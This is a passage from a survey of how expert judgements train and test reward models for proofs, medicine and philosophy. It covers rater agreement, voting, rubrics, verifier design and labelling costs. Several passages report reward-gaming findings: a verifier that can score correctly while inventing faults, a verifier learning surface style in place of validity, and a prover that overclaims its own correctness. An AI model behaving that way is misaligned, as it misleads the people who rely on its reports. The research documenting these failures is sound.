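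Averaging the lay raters' scores brought them much closer to the experts' scores. The lay average agreed with the expert average at 0.53, 0.51 and 0.41, so a group of lay raters recovers some of what a single one misses. People who learned the same conventions will agree even where the conventions are wrong, so agreement doesn't show that raters are right.

Specialists agree with one another on preference ratings about as often as other raters do. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to choose between two models' answers to 25 questions in their own field. The dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%, where chance would give 50%. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors, who were not specialists, agreed 72.6% of the time on more general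 tasks.

The specialists' written reasons showed their expertise. One dietitian pointed out a misleading claim about carbohydrates, and a psychologist objected to an answer that suggested a diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4, which the study used as a stand-in for the experts, often missed such problems and agreed with the specialists' choices only 64% of the time in dietetics and 60% in mental health. Telling it to act as an expert raised agreement by four percentage points in each field.

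*MedPRMBench* reports the largest test of agreement among specialists on step labels. Two physicians independently reviewed the same 1,000 flawed chains, which contained 5,763 steps. They gave the same label to 84.7% of steps, for a kappa of 0.691, which Zheng and colleagues describe as substantial.

That figure probably overstates how well physicians would agree if they labeled the steps without seeing proposed labels. Both reviewers saw the same proposal, and accepting it counted as giving those labels, so two hurried reviewers who accepted everything would have agreed perfectly. The mix of steps also raised kappa. The two figures imply that chance agreement was only about 50%, which means that right and wrong steps were about equally common. If the physicians had agreed just as often on chains where 15% of the steps were wrong, kappa would have been about 0.40.

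Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-Ben*, had annotators look for errors without showing them proposed labels. Three annotators read each of the benchmark's 3,595 model-written solutions to science and logic problems, marked the first wrong step and wrote down the reason. The science annotators had bachelor's degrees in the subject, so they were better informed than crowd workers but hardly senior specialists. If the three disagreed, each saw the others' labels and reasons and could accept them or write a rebuttal. In a second round, they read the rebuttals and could change their minds.

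Sun and colleagues discarded about 15% of the solutions, either because the annotators still gave three different verdicts or because the final answer was wrong but the annotators could find no error. All three annotators agreed on 76.4% of the remaining solutions, although the separate figures for the nine subjects average nearer 81%. If every discarded solution counts as a disagreement, all three agreed on only about two-thirds of the original set, even after two rounds of argument. Among the sciences, agreement was highest in physics (87.2%) and lowest in biology (76.2%), where a larger share of the errors were false claims about the subject itself.

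Better instructions can raise agreement. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), specialists in mathematics and 30 college subjects judged models' answers to questions that included images. In early trials, all three annotators agreed 61% of the time on whether an answer was correct. Some had been marking answers down over points nobody could settle, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The researchers then told annotators to look for major errors and omissions, and explained what counted as major. Unanimous agreement on correctness rose to 75%, and agreement on which of two answers was better rose from 63% to 75%.

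Unanimity among three people is harder to reach than agreement between two. On a yes-or-no question, three annotators who aren't unanimous must split two to one, so one of the three pairs still agrees. Unanimity of 61% therefore corresponds to 74% agreement between pairs, and unanimity of 75% to about 83%, close to the physicians' 84.7%. But part of the improvement came from asking an easier question. Annotators who ignore minor faults will agree more often, but the training data won't record those faults.

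Yasunaga and colleagues also had specialists judge the reasoning behind correct answers, and removed about 40% of the knowledge and mathematics examples because the specialists found a flaw in that reasoning. Checking only the final answers would have passed all of these solutions, though the specialists were far from unanimous.

### Carelessness, unclear instructions or real dispute

Raters may disagree because one of them was careless, the instructions were ambiguous, or experts in the field are divided. Developers need to know which, because the remedies differ.

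A few bad raters are seldom the main cause of disagreement among specialists. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements in which 186 physicians marked whether a model's medical answer met one criterion in a rubric. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences in their overall leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation in their marks. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points.

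The criterion the physicians were applying explained another 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. This share could include mistakes by a usually careful physician who misreads one answer in ten, or the judgments of a cardiologist who is strict about blood thinners and lenient about everything else. Most cases had only two graders and nobody graded the same case twice, so the data can't separate a lapse of attention from a settled professional opinion.

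Missing information was one identifiable cause of disagreement among physicians. When the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, the odds of a split were 2.55 times as high, which would raise a 20% chance to 39%. Genuine medical uncertainty made almost no difference (1.01 times), perhaps because physicians can agree that an answer handles an open question well without agreeing on how to settle it. Borgohain and Mariathas estimate that missing information accounts for only about 3% of the variation, so filling the gaps in the conversations would still leave most of the disagreement.

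*ClinConsensus* (2026) compares two independent groups of physicians, and many of the disagreements were about borderline answers. In typical examples, a broadly plausible answer leaves the follow-up plan or the threshold for emergency care implicit, and one physician treats the missing step as understood while another treats it as absent. This problem will often affect step labels in medicine, because an argument written for colleagues leaves out what they already know.

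Even conscientious people can agree very little when their instructions are unclear. In an astronomy pilot for *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a non-expert and a professional annotation team labelled 90 items from paper abstracts, with a kappa of 0.17. The paper attributes this partly to the phrase "substantially resolved", because the instructions didn't specify how sceptical a reader should be before calling a scientific question resolved. Two language models from different companies reached 0.60 with each other on the same items, but every model agreed far less with either set of human labels. A developer who measured quality by consistency would have picked the models, with no evidence that their reading was right.

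Some disagreements among experts remain even after everyone has understood the question and checked their work. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists reached 75.3% concordance on breast biopsies and only 48% on borderline abnormalities. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) concludes that expert labels should not be treated as the truth, because its three experts sometimes had reasonable disagreements. It instead judges crowds and models against the experts' level of agreement with one another.

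Asking the same expert again a month later would reveal disagreement caused by carelessness, and rewriting the instructions would reveal disagreement caused by ambiguity. A real dispute should remain after both checks. Written reasons make a real dispute easier to recognise, which gives critiques an advantage over bare labels regardless of how the model trains on them.

### What happens to minority views

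Training usually needs one label per item, so developers take a vote or appoint someone to decide. Voting works well against careless mistakes. If three experts each mislabel 10% of steps independently, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that inconsistent raters' errors lean in one direction, so they don't cancel out. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. These were value judgements, and errors of reasoning may behave differently.

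Majority voting also works against a legitimate minority. Suppose 30% of the specialists in a field belong to one school of thought and 70% to another, and the developer picks three at random to judge each argument on which the schools disagree. The minority's view prevails on 21.6% of these arguments. With nine specialists per argument, it prevails on about 10%, so adding raters reduces its share further. If the developer uses three raters and keeps only unanimous judgments, it discards 63% of the disputed arguments, and the minority's view prevails on 7% of the rest. The labels then overstate agreement in the field, and the model learns that one school is nearly always right.

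*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats disagreement between experts as part of what researchers should study, and cites earlier work showing that majority votes can erase important differences between annotators. Whether losing those differences matters depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the developer's own judgement, those who provide evidence about facts, and those who have authority to decide the matter. Screening PRM800K's contractors against the researchers' labels fits the first role, and on that view a dissenting label is an error. If specialists provide evidence, a 2–1 split is weaker evidence than a 3–0 vote, and a single label hides the difference. If they have authority, overruling a recognised school of thought needs a justification beyond the majority vote.

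Adjudication replaces the majority's view with one person's. A senior specialist can catch a mistake that two juniors share, but if the same adjudicator settles every dispute, every decision will follow that person's school of thought. *LSR-Ben*'s rounds of argument are better in this respect because a lone annotator with a good reason can persuade the other two, although the lone annotator can also give in just because the others keep arguing.

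*MedPRMBench* has no third physician to adjudicate and keeps a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models support it. Zheng and colleagues excluded 1,600 of 14,982 candidate cases because the corrections failed this test. The filter will catch careless mistakes, but it will also tend to remove corrections that rest on knowledge the models lack, and that knowledge is the main reason for hiring a physician.

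One of the benchmark's error types, dismissing a legitimate alternative, offers a better way to settle some disputes. Surgery and focused radiotherapy are both accepted first treatments for some early cancers, so an argument for either can be sound, but it is an error to claim that only one is acceptable. Physicians who prefer different treatments could still agree on that label. Where no such label is available, a developer can keep the individual votes and train the reward model to predict the split. If two of three specialists accept a step, its target is then 0.67 instead of 1. Zheng and colleagues also publish the physicians' initial judgements and the models' votes, so other researchers can settle the disputes by a different rule.

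## What has expert judgement achieved where there is no answer key?

Most of the training experiments above used questions with known answers, even if only to measure the result, but specialists spend much of their time on questions without them. When the task is to prove a theorem, the conclusion is given, so only the proof is left to judge. Good medical advice can take several forms, and philosophers still dispute conclusions after centuries of argument. To train a model on such questions, a developer needs a judgement of the argument itself.

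### Scoring proofs

DeepSeek, the company behind DeepSeek-R1, trained a model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical language. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, began with 17,503 problems from a website for competition mathematics. An earlier DeepSeek model attempted them. Its proofs tended to be short and full of errors, so the researchers had it revise them over several rounds. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of the proofs on three levels:

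- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof with every step justified;
- 0.5 for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or missing details;
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap.

The experts gave each proof a single score and did not label its steps. The scores were for training a verifier, which criticises a proof without seeing a reference solution and then gives it a score of its own. If the expert's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier earns

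reward = 1 − |s′ − s|

provided that its response has the required format. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof the expert scored 1 earns 0.5.

This reward depends only on the score, so the verifier can get all of it while reporting faults that don't exist. For example, the five-step argument about the infinite sum would probably score 0 because it rests on the false claim in step 3. A verifier that gives it 0 gets the full reward whether it cites that claim or wrongly says that some of the terms are not positive.

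### Scoring the critiques

Shao and colleagues closed this gap by giving the experts a second task. The experts read the verifier's critiques and scored them 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the faults were real and justified the verifier's score. The researchers used these scores to train a meta-verifier, a model that grades critiques. The verifier's reward then became

reward = (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

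where m is the meta-verifier's score for the critique. In the example, the verifier that objects to step 3 still earns 1, but the one that invents a fault now earns nothing. Because the formula multiplies the two parts, a correct score can't make up for a false critique.

On proofs held back from training, the average quality of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while it predicted the experts' scores as accurately as before. Training the verifier to match scores had therefore left some of its critiques flawed. A developer who needs only a score gains little from this step, but a person or model that uses the critique to repair a proof needs the faults it describes to be real.

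The improvement from 0.85 to 0.96 is less certain than it looks, because the meta-verifier measured it and the verifier had been trained to score well with that same model. Gao and colleagues found over-optimisation in this situation. Expert scores for the new critiques would be better evidence.

### Training the prover

The verifier then supplied the reward for a second model, the prover, which writes the proofs. Shao and colleagues found that a prover asked to assess its own work tended to call it correct even when the verifier easily found faults. They therefore had it follow each proof with a critique and a score of that proof, and rewarded both parts:

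R = 0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z

R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z rewards the self-assessment and is calculated as before, by multiplying a measure of how close the prover's score is to the verifier's by the meta-verification score for the critique.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Prover's self-assessment | R_Y | R_Z | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claims 1, sound critique | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
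| 0.5 | Admits 0.5, sound critique | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | Claims 1, worthless critique | 0.5 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 0 | Admits 0, sound critique | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 0 | Claims 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

For a half-right proof, an honest self-assessment adds 0.24 to the reward. The quality of the proof still counts for more, since a half-right proof with a false claim of perfection earns more than a worthless proof with an honest admission that it is worthless. The prover does best to find and repair the faults in its draft before it finishes.

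DeepSeek repeated the cycle several times. Each better prover wrote proofs that were harder to check, and labels for those proofs improved the verifier. Experts labelled the proofs at first, but an automated procedure did so in the last two rounds.

### Contest results

For the hardest problems, the model wrote 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each. It then paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight critiques and wrote a revision for every pair, producing 512 new proofs per round. The search ran for up to 16 rounds and stopped early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematical experts graded the best proof for each problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the China Mathematical Olympiad (CMO) and the Putnam, a North American competition for undergraduates.

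| Contest | Problems fully solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| CMO 2024 | 4 of 6, and part of another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12, and the other with minor errors | 98.3% (118 of 120 points) |

The first two scores are at gold-medal level, and the best human score on that Putnam was 90. Shao and colleagues don't name the graders, but these results are still more convincing than the model's lead over GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 of DeepSeek's own problems, which was measured with the same verifier used to train the prover.

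The experiment shows that a model can learn to write rigorous proofs from a reward that began with experts' judgements. It can't show how much those judgements contributed, because Shao and colleagues trained no comparison model on preference ratings of the same proofs and don't report how many proofs the experts scored. The long search also helped. Shao and colleagues note that Seed-Prover, which writes proofs in a formal language that a program can check, also solved five of the six IMO problems. With this method, no expert has to judge whether a proof is valid, but medicine and philosophy have no equivalent.

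### Learning the style of a good proof

A verifier trained on people's verdicts may learn what acceptable proofs look like instead of what makes them valid. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, found signs of this in a public collection of about 3,000 training proofs that people had marked as correct or incorrect. They wrote a rule that ignores the mathematics and accepts a proof only if it contains three hyphens in a row and the problem doesn't contain the word "triangle". On the collection's test proofs, the rule was right 65% of the time, ahead of GPT-4.1. Language models often fail at geometry, and the OpenAI models that wrote many of the correct proofs often separate sections with hyphens.

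The human labels on these proofs were right an estimated 90.4% of the time, while GPT-OSS-120B reached 87.7% without any training on the collection. Mahdavi and colleagues concluded that the labels were too noisy to improve a model that strong, so they trained a weaker one with 30 billion parameters.

The model was tested on 204 more reliably labelled proofs from 2025 competitions. Of the proofs it accepted, 23% were correct before training and 54% afterwards, but stricter instructions had already raised the untrained model's figure to 58%.

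To test whether the model had become better at mathematics, Mahdavi and colleagues also gave it solutions to 19 difficult problems with known answers. Half of the solutions had the right answer, so accepting solutions at random would give a score of 50%. Of the solutions the model accepted, 60% had the right answer before training and 63% after, a difference that could be due to chance. The model also became much stricter, accepting 17% of the solutions with right answers, down from 67%. Some of those rejections may have been fair, since a right answer can come with a poor justification. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that training taught the model to notice missing justifications and be more cautious, without improving its understanding of the mathematics.

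DeepSeek's verifier probably learned more than a taste for style, because a prover trained only to satisfy that taste would be unlikely to score 118 on the Putnam. Meta-verification may have helped by requiring each fault the verifier reported to be real. Neither group tested that explanation, and the two projects also differed in model strength, labels and amount of training.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

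In medicine and other professions, experts' knowledge mostly reaches the model through rubrics. A specialist writes down what a good answer must contain, and a language model then checks thousands of answers against the list. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the simplest formula for turning the results into a reward:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

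Each c is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is the criterion's weight. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. A fourth category, pitfalls, covers mistakes the answer should avoid and has a weight of 0.9.

One of their example questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3, or 780 units, but the reference answer is only about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause complications. A model could do the calculation correctly and recommend the full 780.

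| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 1.0 | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | No |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | No |
| Shows the calculation, then the reduced dose | 0.7 | No |
| Uses the patient's data accurately | 0.7 | Yes |
| Interprets the base deficit, a measure of the acidity | 0.3 | Yes |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | No |

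The reward is 2.0 / 5.3, or about 0.38. An answer that recommends 150 units and explains the danger, but leaves out the formula and the calculation, meets the other five criteria and earns 3.6 / 5.3, or 0.68. GRPO will favour the safe answer if the model writes both, but if every answer in the group recommends 780 units, it will favour the best-presented one, even though that dose is an overdose.

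Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one mark from 1 to 10, so the judge decided how much each criterion counted. This worked better overall than the fixed weights, although it makes a low mark harder to explain.

### Physicians' rubrics in training

Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a test of medical answers. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations and draws on 262 physicians in 60 countries. The rubrics contain about 48,000 criteria, which a language model applies to the answers. The survey also reports that leading models' average scores had doubled within a year, but their worst-case performance was still a third lower. Averaging over criteria can hide the failures that matter most to patients.

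HealthBench is mainly a test, but Gunjal and colleagues used some of its rubrics for training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model in several ways on 3,500 of the conversations and tested each version on 1,000 others. For the rubric-trained models in this comparison, a judge given the whole rubric gave each answer a single mark.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
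| Judge's mark, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics beat a plain score by 10.9 points, but a language model's rubrics did just as well when the model could read a reference answer first. Gunjal and colleagues treat reference answers as a substitute for experts' guidance. On that reading, the expert's knowledge matters more than whether the expert writes the rubric.

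The table also helps separate the effect of the expert's knowledge from the effect of the form in which the judge receives it. A reference answer alone raised the baseline score by 7.8 points, a rubric alone raised it by 8.1, and the two together raised it by 12. So the rubric helped even when no expert had contributed to it, presumably because it made the judge look at specific points.

All these scores come from a test that uses the same kind of rubric as the training, which favours the models trained on rubrics. A language model was the judge in both, and in the main experiments it was the same one, GPT-4o-mini, so the trained models may have learned some of its tendencies. Rubric training did carry over to a multiple-choice science test, where it beat training on the plain mark by up to 7% in relative terms. But Gunjal and colleagues trained no model on preference ratings, the most important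 comparison here, even though they present rubrics as an alternative to reward models fitted to preferences.

Their other tests suggest that physicians might still be hard to replace when it comes to writing pitfalls. Removing the pitfalls from the model-written rubrics left the score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a language model is poor at writing pitfalls because this requires anticipating the most common or dangerous mistakes. An experienced clinician has seen many of these mistakes, but the experiment didn't test pitfalls written by clinicians, so it remains a guess that theirs would be better.

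### Rewarding the steps of a medical argument

A HealthBench rubric grades a finished answer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FaithMed*, worked with clinicians on criteria for the reasoning that leads to it. Their model answers medical questions by searching a collection of documents over several turns, and the criteria follow the five stages of evidence-based medicine:

- ask a clear clinical question;
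- acquire relevant evidence;
- appraise how well the evidence bears on the question;
- apply it to the particular patient;
- assess the whole argument before deciding.

The researchers started with 26 criteria. A program merged overlapping ones, dropped those that nearly every answer met or failed, and rewrote those that seldom applied. A medical expert edited the 15 that remained. During training, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite checked each step against the criteria for the stages relevant at that point. It judged an opening search request on the question asked and the evidence sought, but judged the use of evidence only after a search had found some. Training compared each step with others taken in a similar situation and added the result to an ordinary reward for the right final answer.

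Zhang and colleagues compared three rewards on seven medical tests. These tests have an answer key, so the experiment can show whether rewarding better reasoning also produces more right answers. The figures are average accuracy, and "imitation" means the model had first learned to copy successful attempts by DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Answer check only | Answer check and a rubric score for the whole attempt | Answer check and a rubric score for each step |
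|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 41.0% | 41.5% | 47.8% |
| 4 billion parameters | 56.5% | 56.8% | 61.2% |
| 1.7 billion, after imitation | 46.0% | 43.8% | 47.1% |
| 4 billion, after imitation | 57.4% | 57.1% | 59.5% |

Without imitation, scoring each step added an average of 5.8 points over answer checks alone. Scoring the whole attempt added almost nothing, although the judge applied the same clinical criteria. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to credit assignment. When the whole attempt gets one score, an early search request receives the same reward as everything that follows, so the model can learn to avoid a good search because it misread the results. This is stronger evidence for judging steps than the early experiments in mathematics, because the language model was trained directly on the step scores.

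The benefit was smaller, at 1.1 and 2.1 points, for models that had already learned by imitation. It also varied across tests. More than half of the larger model's gain without imitation came from one test of medical calculations, where its accuracy rose from 39.0% to 56.5%. On one of the other tests, it did slightly worse than with answer checks alone.

The reasoning also improved by the rubric's standards. The larger model's score for appraising evidence rose from 26.1 to 48.5 out of 100, and its score for assessing its own argument rose from 9.0 to 19.1. In one published example, a 12-year-old had leprosy with four skin patches. The untrained model recommended the three-drug treatment for adults with the more widespread form. The trained model applied the six-patch threshold for that form from the retrieved guidance and recommended two drugs. Zhang and colleagues chose which examples to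 publish. Even after training, most arguments failed the criteria for a final assessment.

The experiment doesn't show that the criteria had to come from clinicians, because no version used criteria written by anyone else. Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Failure Cascades*, got good results with a stand-in expert. They had GPT-5 mini judge each step of a model's reasoning about medical images, using a written rationale and the correct answer as a guide. If the final answer was wrong, training penalised invalid steps, and the penalty for step k of K grew the earlier the step came:

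penalty = e^(1 − (k−1)/(K−1)) × |A|

Here |A| is the size of the adjustment GRPO would have made to the whole attempt. An invalid first step receives about 2.7 times that adjustment, and an invalid last step receives exactly that adjustment. The adjustments differ because in their data an early mistake usually led to more mistakes. The method beat ordinary GRPO with all four models they tried, and early failures in the reasoning fell from 58.6% to 13.4%.

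### Rubrics in other professions

Researchers have also used expert rubrics in finance, though for a narrower task than argument. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) at the investment firm Vanguard trained a small model to rewrite users' questions so that a search system finds the right documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers used the explanations to make a rubric with four criteria, such as whether the rewrite keeps the user's meaning and the important names. A language model then scored rewrites 0, 1 or 2 on each criterion.

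They combined the rubric with an automatic measure of the search results. The combined reward distinguished between attempts at the same question in 44% of groups, compared with only 6.5% for a plain hit-or-miss reward. GRPO learns only from such differences, so the combined reward let it learn from far more groups. Yet search results improved by only 6 to 7% at best. Some of that improvement came from the automatic measure, and the test questions came from a general collection rather than from finance.

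A model can write a useful rubric without an expert when an answer key exists. In *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026) gave a language model failed attempts at problems in programming, mathematics and chemical engineering, along with the correct solutions. From these, the model compiled a list of about 250 typical errors for each field. A judge given this list recognised faulty reasoning more often, and a model trained on the judge's verdicts performed nearly as well as one trained by checking answers, using less than 20% as many known answers.

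Their method depends on those known answers to identify the failed attempts. In a field without them, someone has to decide which attempts failed before a model can describe how they failed. *Rubrics as Rewards* offers similar evidence, since its model-written rubrics lost 3.9 points when the model had no reference answer.

Rubrics can also be useful alongside an answer key. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the method, describes work in which combining answer checks for closed questions with rubrics for open ones did better than using either alone. It also describes rubrics that penalise false steps in mathematics that an answer check would miss.

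### Preference ratings for clinical notes

Physicians can also simply choose between finished texts. In *Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter model to turn a doctor-patient conversation into the doctor's note. Much of a note is summary, but the "Assessment and Plan" section requires medical reasoning.

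The model first learned from notes written by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. Three physicians then compared pairs of the model's own notes, and the researchers used the physicians' choices for two rounds of direct preference optimisation. Two of the three said the notes improved noticeably after the first round and contained fewer invented facts.

In a blind test on 40 conversations, three physicians rated notes written by the trained model, by doctors and by Gemini. They rated the trained model's notes "acceptable" or better for accuracy, completeness and readiness for use in 90.4% of individual evaluations. In the "Assessment and Plan" section, the model's notes scored 0.1 points higher than the doctors' for readiness on a five-point scale, but slightly lower for accuracy. Wang and colleagues suggest that physicians may forgive a small factual error in a note that needs little editing. If so,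 a model trained on their preferences would learn to make the same trade-off, which is reasonable if a doctor will check the note but risky otherwise.

Gemini received the highest marks on all three measures without any training on these preferences. The test didn't include the model as it was before training on the physicians' choices, so the effect of those choices is unknown. The model also gained some of the physicians' knowledge from its earlier training examples, which Gemini wrote in the note format that a panel of internists had agreed was best before training began.

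The study shows that specialists' preference ratings can be part of a successful medical project. It doesn't show whether a rubric or written criticism from the same three physicians would have helped more. The rubric experiments don't settle this either, because none of them included preference ratings.

### Rating arguments without settled conclusions

Physicians can often learn later whether a treatment worked, but some fields lack even that feedback. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith calls work that experiments and formal methods can't easily check "conceptual research", and thinks making AI systems safe may require a lot of it.

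A group at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has collected experts' ratings of arguments about questions with no answer key. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available* states the group's premise that the quality of an argument in its context is easier to judge than the conclusion. For example, two philosophers who disagree about whether animals have rights may still agree that an objection misreads the position it attacks.

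Each item in the dataset contains a position, a critique that tries to refute it and an expert's ratings of the critique. The subjects include decision theory, ethics, the philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) describes 951 rated critiques, and Epoch AI, a research institute, lists a larger version with 1,461 critiques of 560 positions and 2,140 ratings. The experts give each critique an overall rating. They also rate how central the attacked point is to the position, how strongly the critique attacks that point, whether the critique's claims are correct, how clear it is, how much of it is irrelevant and whether it keeps to one issue.

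To compare a model's ratings with an expert's, the group adds up the differences. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) gives the formula for critiques that the expert found reasonably clear, with every rating between 0 and 1:

loss = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × irrelevance + 0.05 × single issue

Each term is the absolute difference between the model's rating and the expert's, so a perfect match gives a loss of 0. Suppose a critique convincingly refutes a side remark. The expert rates its strength 0.9, its centrality 0.2 and its overall quality 0.2. A model that treats the remark as the main point gives 0.8 for centrality and 0.7 overall, and matches the expert's other ratings. The product of centrality and strength is 0.18 for the expert and 0.72 for the model, so the loss is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.54, or about 0.36.

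So far, researchers have mainly used the ratings as a test. Models with greater general capability match the experts better, but *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* reports that reasoning before rating doesn't usually help. In mathematics, however, Fan and colleagues' verifier learned to judge steps well only when it reasoned first. Perhaps the habits models learn from problems with answer keys are of little use on contested questions. The ratings may also partly reflect one expert's taste, which reasoning wouldn't reveal. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* uses the dataset only to check whether training a model to avoid risks changes how it judges arguments.

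Training on such ratings has barely begun. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* uses the same dataset and raises as a central question whether the experts' judgements can improve models as well as measure them. DeepSeek's work suggests how they might. The experts in this dataset rate criticisms of a position, much as DeepSeek's experts graded the verifier's critiques of a proof, so a model trained on the ratings would be a kind of meta-verifier for philosophy. That model could help to train a critic, which could then help to train a model that argues.

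The 2,140 ratings are not many fewer than the 3,000 or so proofs that Mahdavi and colleagues used, so the amount of data is a less serious obstacle than the early version's reliance on one rater. Emery Cooper produced the vast majority of the ratings in that version, and three colleagues each rated more than 100 of the same items to check hers. A judge trained on it would learn mostly what one careful reader thinks of an argument.

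It would also be hard to find out whether the judge had learned the wrong thing. Mahdavi and colleagues tested theirs on problems with known answers and found that it still accepted many wrong solutions. Philosophical arguments can't be checked this way, so only other experts could tell whether the judge had learned to recognise good arguments or only to reproduce its teacher's opinions.

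## How can scarce expert time be made to go further?

One person produced most of the ratings in the first release of Redwood Research's dataset of arguments. Few projects depend so heavily on one expert, but expert time limits nearly all of them. One reinforcement learning run can produce more than a hundred thousand outputs, and no developer will have specialists criticise every one.

### What expert labels cost

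Experts' pay varies widely. Yasunaga and colleagues offered specialists $250 an hour to check models' answers and the reasoning behind them. For *LexPilot* (2026), a test of legal chatbots in China, researchers paid two reviewers with master's degrees in law $15 an hour. Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers, gives its average as $111 an hour and advertises $110 to $250 for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters have offered civil rights attorneys $400 an hour. AITraining.jobs's *The AI Training Rate Card* lists the typical advertised rate for work in law, medicine and finance as $300 an hour on one platform and $24 on another.

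Developers pay more than the experts receive. Dagens PS reports that Mercor takes in about $2 billion a year and pays out over $4 million a day. If those figures are comparable, developers pay up to $1.37 for each dollar an expert receives. Mercor's chief executive says demand is three to four times what the company can supply.

The hours experts spend matter as much as their hourly rate. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 52 annotators, most of them with graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field, judged every step of 200 solutions to Olympiad-level problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written the solutions. On average a solution took 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review, and the longest took up to four hours. The total was 510 hours for 1,860 steps, or about 16 minutes a step. The annotators also wrote a short justification for each label,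 according to *Evaluating Olympiad-Grade Math Reasoning for Salesforce AI Research*, an account by Turing, the company that supplied them. The hours therefore produced something close to a written critique.

Simple judgements are far quicker. The two reviewers for *LexPilot* each took 15 hours to label 800 legal questions as complete or incomplete, just over a minute per question.

Suppose a developer wants step labels on 10,000 arguments as long and as hard as those in *Hard2Verify*. Grading takes 15,000 hours, and review brings the total to 25,500. Leaving out the platform's fee, the bill would be:

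| Hourly rate | Grading only | Grading and review |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | $0.2 million | $0.4 million |
| $111 | $1.7 million | $2.8 million |
| $250 | $3.8 million | $6.4 million |
| $400 | $6.0 million | $10.2 million |

At $250 an hour, each step label costs about $69. The work is also slow. *When Reviews Disagree* (2026), in which annotators spent 30 to 40 minutes on each pair of scientific peer reviews, capped the working day at six hours to limit fatigue. Under that cap, 52 annotators would need about 82 working days. The estimate may be too low for original research, because Pandit and colleagues' annotators had an official solution to consult, but it's certainly too high for school mathematics.

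Preference ratings save expert time mainly when the rater doesn't check the work, so with proofs the saving may be small. Lightman and colleagues point out that without an easily checked final answer, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to looking for its first mistake. A specialist who wants to know which of two proofs is valid therefore has to do most of the work of labelling the steps, possibly for both proofs.

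### Choosing what the expert reads

Developers can avoid paying people to read outputs that would do little to improve a reward model. In the first phase of the PRM800K project, contractors judged several candidates for each next step and could write their own if all were bad. The candidates were often repetitive, and contractors spent a lot of time on long, uninteresting solutions. This phase supplied only about 5% of the labels.

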